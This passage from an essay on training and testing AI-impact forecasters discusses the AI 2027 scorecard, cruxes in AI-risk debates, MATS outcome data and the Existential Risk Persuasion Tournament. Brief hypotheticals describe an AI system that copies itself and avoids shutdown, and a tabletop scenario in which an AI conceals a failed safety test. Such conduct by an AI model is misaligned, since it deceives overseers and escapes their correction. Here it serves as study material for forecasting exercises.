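Lifland and Kokotajlo had to make choices that affected their grade. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, with a median of 84%. They averaged the categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they didn't want to count so heavily. That reason is sensible, but they gave it after seeing the results. Averaging the categories put reality further behind their scenario, so it doesn't suggest that they were trying to flatter themselves.

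Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a reader took a figure of 80% to mean that AI companies' revenue was behind the prediction. One of the graders explained that the figure was an average, with revenue ahead of its prediction and valuation still behind.

The pace later rose to about 75%. In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give a range of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and how one averages them. They had also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Removing expired predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but the earlier and later figures are then based on different questions, and some of the rise may come from that change.

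They also wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure of public attention, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. They may well be right, but authors are more likely to doubt a measure when it contradicts their prediction, and a trainer should be suspicious of any measure that authors replace only after a prediction fails.

They judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on pace, with verdicts such as "fairly accurate", but these passages left more room for interpretation than the numbers did. To their credit, they pointed out that one long passage about how companies train AI systems was already true when they published it, and called it an easy prediction. One reader complained that they had put the leading company 0 to 2 months ahead without naming it. Another noted that nobody can grade claims that a model is "aligned" until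 something goes wrong.

The hardest prediction to grade was uplift, AI Futures Project's term for how much AI speeds up AI research. The group had overestimated the uplift of early 2025, partly because a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had not yet found that AI tools slowed programmers down. It told a reader that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had estimated for early that year, so the grade reflects a wrong starting point as well as slow progress. By August, estimates of how much AI sped up coding ranged from METR's 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

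In November 2026, the same measure moved their forecasts the other way, to much earlier dates. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected an AI system that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

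They may have been right to change their minds so much if METR's estimate is accurate. But the estimate is a judgement with a wide range and concerns one company, so it is much weaker feedback than a survey result or a published revenue figure.

Other forecasters have ways of limiting self-serving grades. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) also grades its own annual forecasts, but it keeps the original wording and gives a reason for every verdict. Of ten forecasts from 2025, it counted 2 as hits, 5 as partly right and 3 as misses. It warns readers to be suspicious of the middle category, where a grader has the most room to be generous. An outsider can do the grading instead. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that name, leaves his prediction of AGI by 2027 open and does not count his AI revenue forecast as a success, because revenue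 was behind the figure he had sketched.

A trainer can also fix the data sources, the averaging method and the rules for ambiguous cases on the day the trainee submits the scenario. The trainer can then assign the grading to two people who did not help write the scenario.

### Searching for questions that would change minds

A scenario produces many checkable events, but most of them may have little to do with the question that matters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is a researcher, tried to find the informative ones directly. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters. The ultimate question, as worded in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

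To build a conditional tree, an expert names a nearer event that would change their answer to the ultimate question. They then suppose the event has or hasn't happened, and name a later event that would change their answer again. Each branch ends with a new probability for the ultimate question.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecast of the ultimate question. By this measure, the average question resolving by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Mantic, a forecasting site, lists several of the events from the study:

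- AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030.
- Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030.
- Before 2050, someone shuts down an AI system because it seeks power.
- There is an AI catastrophe before 2050, and the response to it is insufficient.

The revenue question is easy to check. The first and last questions need long definitions before a judge could settle them, and the last two may not resolve for decades. The factor of nine also depends on eight people's predictions about their own future opinions, and nobody yet knows whether they would change their minds that much.

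In its other project, FRI tested whether such questions could settle a disagreement. AI experts and superforecasters had given very different estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cited. The researchers recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The researchers wanted cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030.

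A crux can narrow a disagreement between forecasters. Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down.

| | Chance that testers find this | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk if they find it | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 80% | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Unworried forecaster | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
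| Gap | | 19 points | 16.5 points | 11.5 points |

Each person's current estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is. For the worried forecaster, 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 12% = 20%. The gap between the two people's estimates narrows whatever the answer, because each answer surprises one of them. A question is much less useful if both expect the same answer.

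The best questions in the real study would narrow the disagreement much less. One of the strongest asked whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities of this kind. Based on the participants' own forecasts, its answer would close about 5% of the gap on average, or about one percentage point out of 22.7 for the median pair. For at least half of each group, some question was 5 to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. That is quite a lot for a question that resolves in a few years, but nearly all the disagreement would remain.

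*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also reports that the groups mostly wanted different evidence. Theoretical arguments didn't persuade the sceptics, who said they would respond to demonstrations of harmful AI and to the development of lethal technologies. The concerned group gave more weight to progress in alignment. A trainer who collects signposts from only one side will therefore miss many that would inform the other.

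Neither group moved much towards the other during the study, which was published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Scientists in adversarial collaborations rarely abandon their theories either. In a survey of them, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

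The groups agreed much more about the distant future. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including big falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong and what counts as going wrong. More evidence about the next four years can help with the disagreement over timing, but only if the participants know how fast events should move under each view.

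### When the substitute drifts away from the question

The most common failure in this work is to keep forecasting a convenient measure after it has become a poor guide to the outcome we care about. Benchmark scores are the usual example. They come out quickly and people rarely dispute them, so a forecaster can build an excellent record of predicting them without learning anything about employment.

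People who agree on a benchmark forecast can also disagree about what the scores would mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it points out that someone could expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. A correct benchmark forecast wouldn't show which of them is right.

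In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that this drift has already happened. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Most tasks in such tests have a clear right answer, whereas real work is messier. Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice, and that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't released the same detail. The AI Futures Project based its November revision on Anthropic, so it and Naam could both be right about the companies they studied.

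A test also stops being a useful signpost once AI systems can do nearly everything in it, because further progress no longer shows up in their scores. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research were getting harder to measure.

A trainer can catch some of this drift by asking, before accepting a substitute, how likely the real outcome is if the substitute happens and how likely it is if it doesn't. Suppose a trainee wants to replace the test of beginners' office tasks with a popular exam benchmark. The trainee gives AI systems a 60% chance of scoring above 90% within two years, and puts the chance that office hiring halves at 18% if they do and 16% if they don't. The benchmark will produce a prompt and undisputed Brier score, but its result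 can move the hiring forecast by only about one percentage point, whereas the test of office tasks would have moved it by nine.

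## Practising on questions that cannot be scored

The trainee who wanted to forecast exam scores instead of office tasks had to notice that exam scores are weak evidence about hiring. Forecasters don't learn this from Brier scores, because scoring starts only after somebody has chosen a question and defined its terms. An expert on AGI's impacts also has to judge arguments whose conclusions nobody can check yet, such as those about losing control of AI. People can practise these skills, but most of the feedback they get is other people's opinions.

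### Disentangling a question

Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, called part of this skill "disentanglement research" in a 2017 post about careers in AI policy. According to EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*, he meant sorting out ideas and questions in an area whose core concepts, questions and methods are still poorly defined. He gave Bostrom as an example of someone good at it. Flynn thought a shortage of this work was holding up AI policy. Nobody knew, for instance, whether a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents would help, so he thought it too early to campaign for either.

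He couldn't say how to learn the skill. He had tried such research himself and failed, and he thought the only good sign that someone could do it was that they had done it before. His best advice was to read around, pick a topic and "do magic".

Readers complained that they couldn't recognise the skill from this. One searched the websites of MIRI and Flynn's own institute for "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples with short summaries. Another reader, with experience of medicine, doubted the whole approach. This reader thought that if ten clever outsiders divided the medical establishment into neat hypotheses, someone with years in the field could refute them in minutes. AI strategy depends on companies and governments, which are just as complicated, so time spent inside them might teach more than conceptual work. This objection is a good reason to show every draft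 to an insider.

The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", but the label doesn't show what Flynn changed his mind about. Much of the post was about hiring at an institute that has since closed, so some of the advice would be out of date anyway.

Whether people will keep control of AI systems after AGI arrives is a good question to practise on, because experts dispute what control means. A trainee can start by inventing situations that people would classify differently, then ask what each person is paying attention to.

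| Situation | Can someone shut the AI down? | Does it follow its operators' instructions? | Do people make the decisions? | Can the public restrain the operators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's AI helps its chief executive defy the courts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officials approve thousands of AI recommendations a day without reading them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hospitals depend so heavily on AI that patients would die without it | Only at a terrible cost | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
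| An AI copies itself onto other companies' computers | No | No | No | Yes, but it doesn't help |

Two people could agree on every cell of this table and still argue about whether people are "in control". The table also shows which situations a policy would help in. A law requiring an off switch might help in the last situation but does nothing about the first. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, wanted a classification of AI scenarios so that people could say a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. One column could also be turned into a forecasting question about the share of cases in which officials will overturn the AI's recommendation in 2028.

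A trainer can check whether the distinctions made the words clearer by asking two people to classify the same 20 situations separately. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects their agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If each person says "in control" half the time, they would agree on about 10 of the 20 situations by luck, so agreeing on 12 gives a kappa of only 0.2. If they agree on 17 when the question is whether someone can shut the AI down, and each still says yes half the time, kappa is 0.7. This shows that they now mean the same thing, but the distinction may still be useless, so the trainee should also ask whether anyone would choose a different policy or make a different forecast because of it.

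### What 80,000 Hours looks for

Macrostrategy research covers large questions about humanity's future, such as which AI risks matter most and what a good outcome would be. In its 2026 career review, *Macrostrategy research*, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimated that probably only dozens of people work full time on AI macrostrategy.

The review gives most weight to doing novel research, including "research taste", the ability to notice which questions matter. Candidates also need to write well, understand AI, work largely independently on messy questions, and like abstract work without clear feedback. They don't need a particular degree unless they want to work in a university. 80,000 Hours says forecasting skill can help but is "not always essential".

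Muehlhauser, by contrast, put prediction first. How much emphasis prediction deserves depends on the question. Asking what a good future would look like involves little forecasting, but anyone who argues that power grabs deserve more attention than engineered pandemics relies on a forecast of how likely each is, even if they never write down a number. 80,000 Hours does want candidates who notice when they are uncertain and allow for it in their conclusions. Scoring a candidate's forecasts is one of the few ways to find out whether they do this.

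The profile is advice, and nobody has shown that it predicts who will do well. The review has no data comparing people who have these traits with people who don't, and Zershaaneh, announcing it for 80,000 Hours, said it wasn't comprehensive. Studying only successful researchers can't show whether a trait predicts success. If 90% of them were unusually creative but so were 85% of the people who tried and failed, knowing that a candidate was creative would barely help an employer predict whether they would succeed.

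The successes that 80,000 Hours lists are also cases of researchers influencing others. For example, Bostrom and Carl Shulman were early to argue that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and AI welfare is now on Anthropic's agenda. They persuaded people to take up a neglected question, which is part of the job, but a company can adopt an idea that later turns out to be wrong.

### The training on offer

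80,000 Hours suggests that beginners read widely, write in public, and spend 10 or 20 hours trying to make progress on one research question. It doesn't expect them to discover anything important, but they will find out what the work is like. A 15-hour project on control could go like this:

1. Write down an answer before doing any reading (2 hours).
2. Read the best work on each side (4 hours).
3. List the weaknesses in the first answer and invent situations that test it (3 hours).
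4. Rewrite the answer, changing sides if necessary (3 hours).
5. Send it to an AI researcher and to someone who has worked for a regulator, then revise it when they reply (3 hours).

Trainees who write down their own views before reading are less likely to adopt the opinion of the first author they read, and they have a record of how their views changed. The project can also show them whether they enjoy this kind of thinking, though they may enjoy it without being good at it.

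Writing in public brings objections from strangers, who may know things the trainee's friends don't. But readers also reward an essay for being entertaining or for agreeing with them, and an essay that gets no objections may have had few careful readers.

A course is an efficient way to acquire scholastic expertise. 80,000 Hours recommends BlueDot's AGI Strategy course for learning the strategic landscape, and a worldbuilding course for thinking about what a great future could look like. Tutors can tell whether a student has understood an argument, but they learn less about the student's research taste, because whoever wrote the syllabus has already decided which questions matter.

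Fellowships leave more of that choice to the trainee. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. Forethought, a small organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, runs the stream closest to this job. MATS's *Forethought* lists possible topics, including when to hand power to superhuman AI and whether people could pay misaligned AI to help them. The mentors want fellows who write clearly, can set some of their own direction, and have good taste in choosing it. Each fellow meets a primary mentor once a week, which makes about a dozen meetings over the initial 12-week programme (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*). There, a fellow can see how an experienced researcher abandons a bad idea, which finished papers rarely show.

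80,000 Hours also suggests working first in AI governance or technical safety, where the questions are more concrete and the feedback is better. People learn some humility when an experiment refutes their favourite idea. But, as Nanda warned, people who do well with plentiful feedback may do badly without it.

*Feedbackloop-first Rationality* suggests inventing feedback where there isn't any, and predicts that people can learn to think better even about confusing subjects with poor feedback if they deliberately practise hard exercises. After testing the method for a couple of weeks, its author said it was too early to tell whether it worked. Workshops based on it have used Baba Is You, a puzzle game that quickly shows players whether a plan worked. One commentator doubted that planning in the game is much like planning in real life, and would have been more convinced if participants had solved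 large problems they had long been stuck on.

### What the outcome data measure

MATS has published more about its results than most programmes of this kind. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and MATS now puts the figure at 75% for those who took part before 2026. In an earlier survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Employers evidently want MATS alumni, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have found similar work anyway.

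In 2025 MATS asked alumni what the programme had done for them. Of the 123 who replied, 32 credited it with increasing their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. So most of the benefits they named were about getting known and hired. The 32 who reported more skill were judging their own improvement, and alumni who had done well were probably more likely to reply.

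MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also found that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three rounds. Each round had only 55 to 67 people, and the last two used at least seven predictors. In groups that small, seven useless predictors would seem to explain a tenth or more of the variation by chance. A coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to their later ratings (MATS, 2026). Most people who got in had probably done well on the test, so its value is hard to judge from their ratings.

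MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports on a test of research taste in which 393 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors picked 47% of those with the top grade and 12% of those with the lowest. But if we choose one picked and one rejected applicant at random, the picked one has the higher score only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mentors also seem to have known the results, which could explain part of the relationship. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64 points, the same as the top grade, so the score alone couldn't show whether an applicant had good taste or had used a chatbot.

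MATS gives this test only to applicants for its empirical research track, while applicants for Strategy & Forecasting go straight to the mentors.

None of these numbers shows whether a fellowship improves anyone's judgement about AGI. A better study would compare the last people admitted with the first people on the waiting list, which had about 63 names in the summer 2026 round. A year later, both groups could criticise the same flawed argument, and graders who didn't know who had been a fellow could mark their critiques.

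### Exercises in argument

In one useful exercise, trainees describe an opponent's view, revising until the opponent accepts the description as accurate. Suppose two trainees disagree about whether self-improving AI would transform the economy within a few years. Each writes 200 words on the other's view, including the best reason for it and the objection that its holder finds hardest to answer. The other marks every sentence as right, nearly right or wrong, and the writer revises until nothing needs changing. Neither may argue back until both descriptions have been accepted.

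A trainee who is worried about AI might first summarise an opponent's view as "You think AI will remain a tool because you haven't considered self-improvement." The opponent will reject this because it attributes the view to ignorance. A follower of Narayanan and Kapoor could accept "You think even a self-improving AI would have to wait for drug trials, courts and customers, and that most of the delay comes from them."

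In a harder version, the trainer mixes the trainee's statement with three written by people who hold the view, then asks others who hold it to identify the trainee's. Judges who can't tell the difference will be right about a quarter of the time. This tests whether the trainee understands the view, which may still be mistaken. It also may not bring the two sides closer, as the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration showed.

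Trainees can also predict where an argument will fail. They number its premises and write down the probability that an expert reviewer will consider each one the weakest. Suppose a trainee gives the three premises of the sceptic's argument from missing feedback 15%, 25% and 60%, and the reviewer attacks the first, that skill requires a regular environment and feedback. On the Brier scale from 0 to 2, the trainee scores

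$$(0.15-1)^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.60^2 \approx 1.15$$

Giving each premise a probability of one third would have scored 0.67. The trainee has learned within days that they overlooked something, even though nobody knows whether the sceptic's conclusion is true.

This exercise rewards trainees for predicting what the reviewer will say, and the reviewer may be wrong. Old arguments with known faults are better material. A trainer could hand out Cotra's estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, without the later commentary, and ask which input is most likely to be badly wrong. Trainees who already know the answer can't take part, so the trainer needs a large stock of less famous examples.

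### A tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people play the main actors in an imagined crisis and decide what to do as it develops. The exercise is mainly useful for finding questions that nobody had thought to ask. The following version needs seven people and about three hours.

The exercise is set in March 2029, when one company's AI system does most of the company's research and a rival company is two months behind. The company's safety team discovers that the system concealed a failed test. One person facilitates, and the others play the company's chief executive, its head of safety, the president's adviser, the rival's chief executive, a foreign government and the AI system. The person playing the AI system learns from a sealed card whether the system is trustworthy.

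Before starting, everyone writes down the five questions they think matter most in such a crisis. Each of the six turns covers two months and takes 20 minutes. The players negotiate, and each writes one public action and one secret action. The facilitator decides what happens. If it is unclear whether the foreign government learns about the failed test, for example, each player gives a probability, the facilitator takes the average, and a roll of the dice settles it.

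Afterwards, the players spend half an hour listing the questions that came up during play and that nobody had listed beforehand. For example, the head of safety may have wanted to warn the government, but nobody knew which official had the authority to act on the warning. Someone can look that up the next day, and it might also become a forecasting question about whether a government will create an office with that authority by a certain date.

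The way a game ends is poor evidence about the future. If three games out of four end in war, the facilitator may favour that outcome, or the players may be more reckless than real officials because nobody can get hurt. Playing through a disaster can also make it feel more likely. The trainer should ask players for their probabilities before and after the game, with a written reason for any change. A good reason would be that the player noticed a new way for things to go wrong, not that the game was frightening. Casting a former official as the adviser also helps, because students who have never worked in government will mostly act out their own theories of it.

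### Agreeing with one's mentors

Because much of the feedback in this training is opinion, a trainee can appear to improve by becoming more like the people who give it. The trainee starts using a mentor's vocabulary, writes essays that reach the mentor's conclusions, and raises only objections that the mentor has already answered. The mentor can easily mistake this for good judgement.

The problem might not show up in the ratings. MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS (2026) found that these ratings mostly reflect one overall impression, which accounts for 60 to 70% of their variation. This may be because fellows who are good at one thing are also good at the others, but it could also be because mentors give higher scores on all four to fellows who think as they do. The data can't rule out the second explanation.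 Fellows also have a reason to keep their mentors happy, since they may need a reference.

A researcher who had recently joined Forethought praised its feedback but worried that the organisation was something of an echo chamber, with unusual and highly correlated views of the future. Will MacAskill, who also works there, said that colleagues disagree about a lot, including the risk of an AI takeover and whether to pause AI development. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people can disagree about how dangerous superintelligence will be while all assuming that it will arrive this century. Sharing some assumptions lets a team finish work instead of constantly debating its foundations, but a trainee who hears no other view may not notice that these are assumptions.

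Before each weekly meeting, the trainee can write down an answer to the question they plan to discuss, along with a guess at the mentor's answer. Afterwards, they record whether either of them changed their answer and why. If the trainee moved towards the mentor's answer nine times out of ten and the mentor never changed theirs, the recorded reasons should show why. The mentor may have kept supplying facts the trainee didn't know. But if the usual reason is only that the mentor disagreed, the trainee is deferring. That can be sensible when the mentor knows more, but anyone who later asks both of them for advice shouldn't count their answers as two independent opinions.

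## Testing people by their track records

A trainee who records every change of mind can find out whether they are deferring to a mentor, but not whether the mentor is right. Resolved forecasts can help check this, because their outcomes don't depend on what the mentor believes. The best such test for people who study threats to humanity is a 2022 forecasting tournament. About a fifth of its questions now have answers.

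### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament whose conflicting estimates of extinction risk Narayanan and Kapoor cited. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were domain experts. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from a few years to the rest of the century. Participants made and discussed their forecasts in four stages, and were rewarded both for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

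The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they mostly couldn't. The organisers also wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well have different views of the distant future, but they could study this only after some questions had resolved.

By mid-2025, 38 forecasting questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

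Both groups easily met Muehlhauser's standard that experts should predict better than laypeople. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters did worse against simple rules, failing to beat one that always predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules would do badly in a year when a trend broke, and 38 questions over three years may not include many breaks. But an employer who pays for a forecast expects it to be more accurate than these rules, and on these questions the typical participant's forecasts weren't.

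The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than an individual's, by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. A median works because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so it can't correct a mistake that nearly everybody makes.

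### Four surprises about AI

Most participants made this kind of mistake about AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved, and the last column shows the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
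| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Neither group thought any of these results more likely than not, but the experts gave each one a higher probability than the other group did. The ratios are likelihood ratios, and if it were valid to multiply them, the product of about 65 would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

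Multiplying is valid only if the four results are independent, and they clearly aren't. Large language models produced all four, and they improved faster than either group expected. Forecasters were therefore likely to do well or badly on all four depending on whether they happened to be optimistic about that improvement in 2022. If the results amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of perhaps 2 to 4.

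The climate questions are another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. On both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but they were closer to the truth only on AI. The experts may have known more about AI than the superforecasters, or people who work on a technology may just tend to expect a lot from it.

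### Accuracy and beliefs about the long run

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their views on risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had given the lowest or highest estimates of extinction risk, many people would have taken this as a reason to believe them.

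An employer therefore can't use a good score on the resolved questions to decide which side of the argument about extinction to believe. Suppose two candidates have the same excellent record, but one gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and the other gives it 0.1%. Each can cite the record as evidence of general skill, but neither can use it to show that the other's estimate is wrong.

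The tournament compared short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs, so the result doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-range forecasting. Testing that would require comparing short-run accuracy with long-run accuracy, which nobody can measure until the long-range questions resolve. Good forecasters may turn out to be better at long-range questions too, while still disagreeing about extinction.

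It also doesn't rule out a modest connection between accuracy and beliefs. Scores based on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, and luck makes correlations look smaller. If beliefs are measured without error, then

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose the reliability is 0.4. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.13, and with 169 people it takes about 0.15 to reach significance. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.32, which the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. So a strong connection is unlikely unless the scores are even noisier than this.

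Using only the AI questions to look for a connection between accuracy and worry about AI would count the same surprise again. People who had expected rapid AI progress would score well on these questions, and many of them probably worry more about AI. Their scores would show that they were right about how fast language models would improve, but not that they are right about whether anyone will lose control of those models.

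Before these results, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) had argued for trusting the superforecasters on long-run risk, partly because people with lower risk estimates were better at predicting other people's answers. Such predictions can be scored without knowing the outcomes of the risks themselves. The paper also reported signs of a pessimistic bias among people who gave high estimates, and cited the little evidence available on track records. In one study, superforecasters had done better than academics at estimating the range in which the effects of development projects would fall.

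The paper concedes that development projects are very different from biological catastrophes over a century. The tournament's results now further weaken the argument from track records, because superforecasters were not clearly more accurate than experts on the questions that have resolved. These results don't affect the other two reasons.

### How far superforecasters beat experts

The belief that superforecasters easily beat experts is older than the tournament. In 2013 the Washington Post's David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that the top amateur forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data.

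Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb looked for every study that compared forecasters with experts, and report finding surprisingly few (*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, 2022). Most versions of the 30% claim are based on one of these, an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the intelligence agencies' tournament, and his colleagues. It found that the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market of intelligence analysts on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014.

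In a prediction market, people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. The Good Judgment Project instead polled forecasters, gave more weight to those with good records, relevant expertise and promising test scores, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The two sides therefore had different forecasters and different ways of combining forecasts. The researchers also chose this polling method after seeing the results, although several other methods did nearly as well.

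In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the American think tank IFP, Leech and Yagudin found that most of the gap between the amateurs and the analysts disappeared in a fair comparison. They estimated the amateurs' remaining advantage at 10%, which wasn't statistically significant. A simple average of the amateurs' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

Leech and Yagudin first wrote that superforecasters had outperformed the analysts. They corrected this after a reader pointed out that the poll included thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters.

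Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two senior staff at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, then replied in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*. They accept that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts, so they offer an indirect comparison. The weighted poll had beaten the analysts, and in the following year a prediction market made up of superforecasters did about as well as the weighted poll. This is reasonable evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market, but it combines results from two different years, and failing to find a difference between two methods doesn't prove that they are equally good.

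The study may not have tested experts in their own fields. Another reader noted that analysts could choose which questions to answer, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It covered 217 questions about infectious diseases, and the experienced forecasters were about 3% better than the experts. People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts in the study had volunteered to make forecasts, so the 3% may understate the forecasters' lead over ordinary experts.

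Forecasters have also done much worse than experts on some questions. American intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021, and later "very high". Metaculus users gave it less than 50% until mid-February. Secret information probably helped the analysts, but nobody has any about how AGI will affect employment in 2035.

IFP's article gives employers a reason to consider forecasters even if experts predict just as well on average. Forecasters have public scores, so employers can find the best ones, but it is much harder to tell which experts predict best. Employers may therefore be choosing between an excellent forecaster and an average expert. They can avoid that choice by scoring experts too.

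In 2022, Leech and Yagudin suggested, with only 40% confidence, that expertise could help significantly in complex fields such as machine learning. The experts' lead on the tournament's AI questions fits this suggestion, but it is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started asking a fixed group of people for AI forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys of 339 experts. The institute deliberately recruited prominent people whom policymakers were likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, leading economists, technical staff at the top AI companies and influential staff at policy organisations.

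LEAP chooses its experts by reputation, which Ericsson warned against, but the choice makes sense because the researchers want to know how much the people who already advise governments can foresee. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts who answered the second survey included 97 researchers from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. It also lists 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

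Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these kinds of experts. That is surprising if economists know more about adoption and computer scientists know more about capabilities. They may have read the same news, or their different knowledge may have led them to similar forecasts. In a later survey, people with similar forecasts often gave conflicting reasons. Some thought companies were building so many data centres because of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue enormously.

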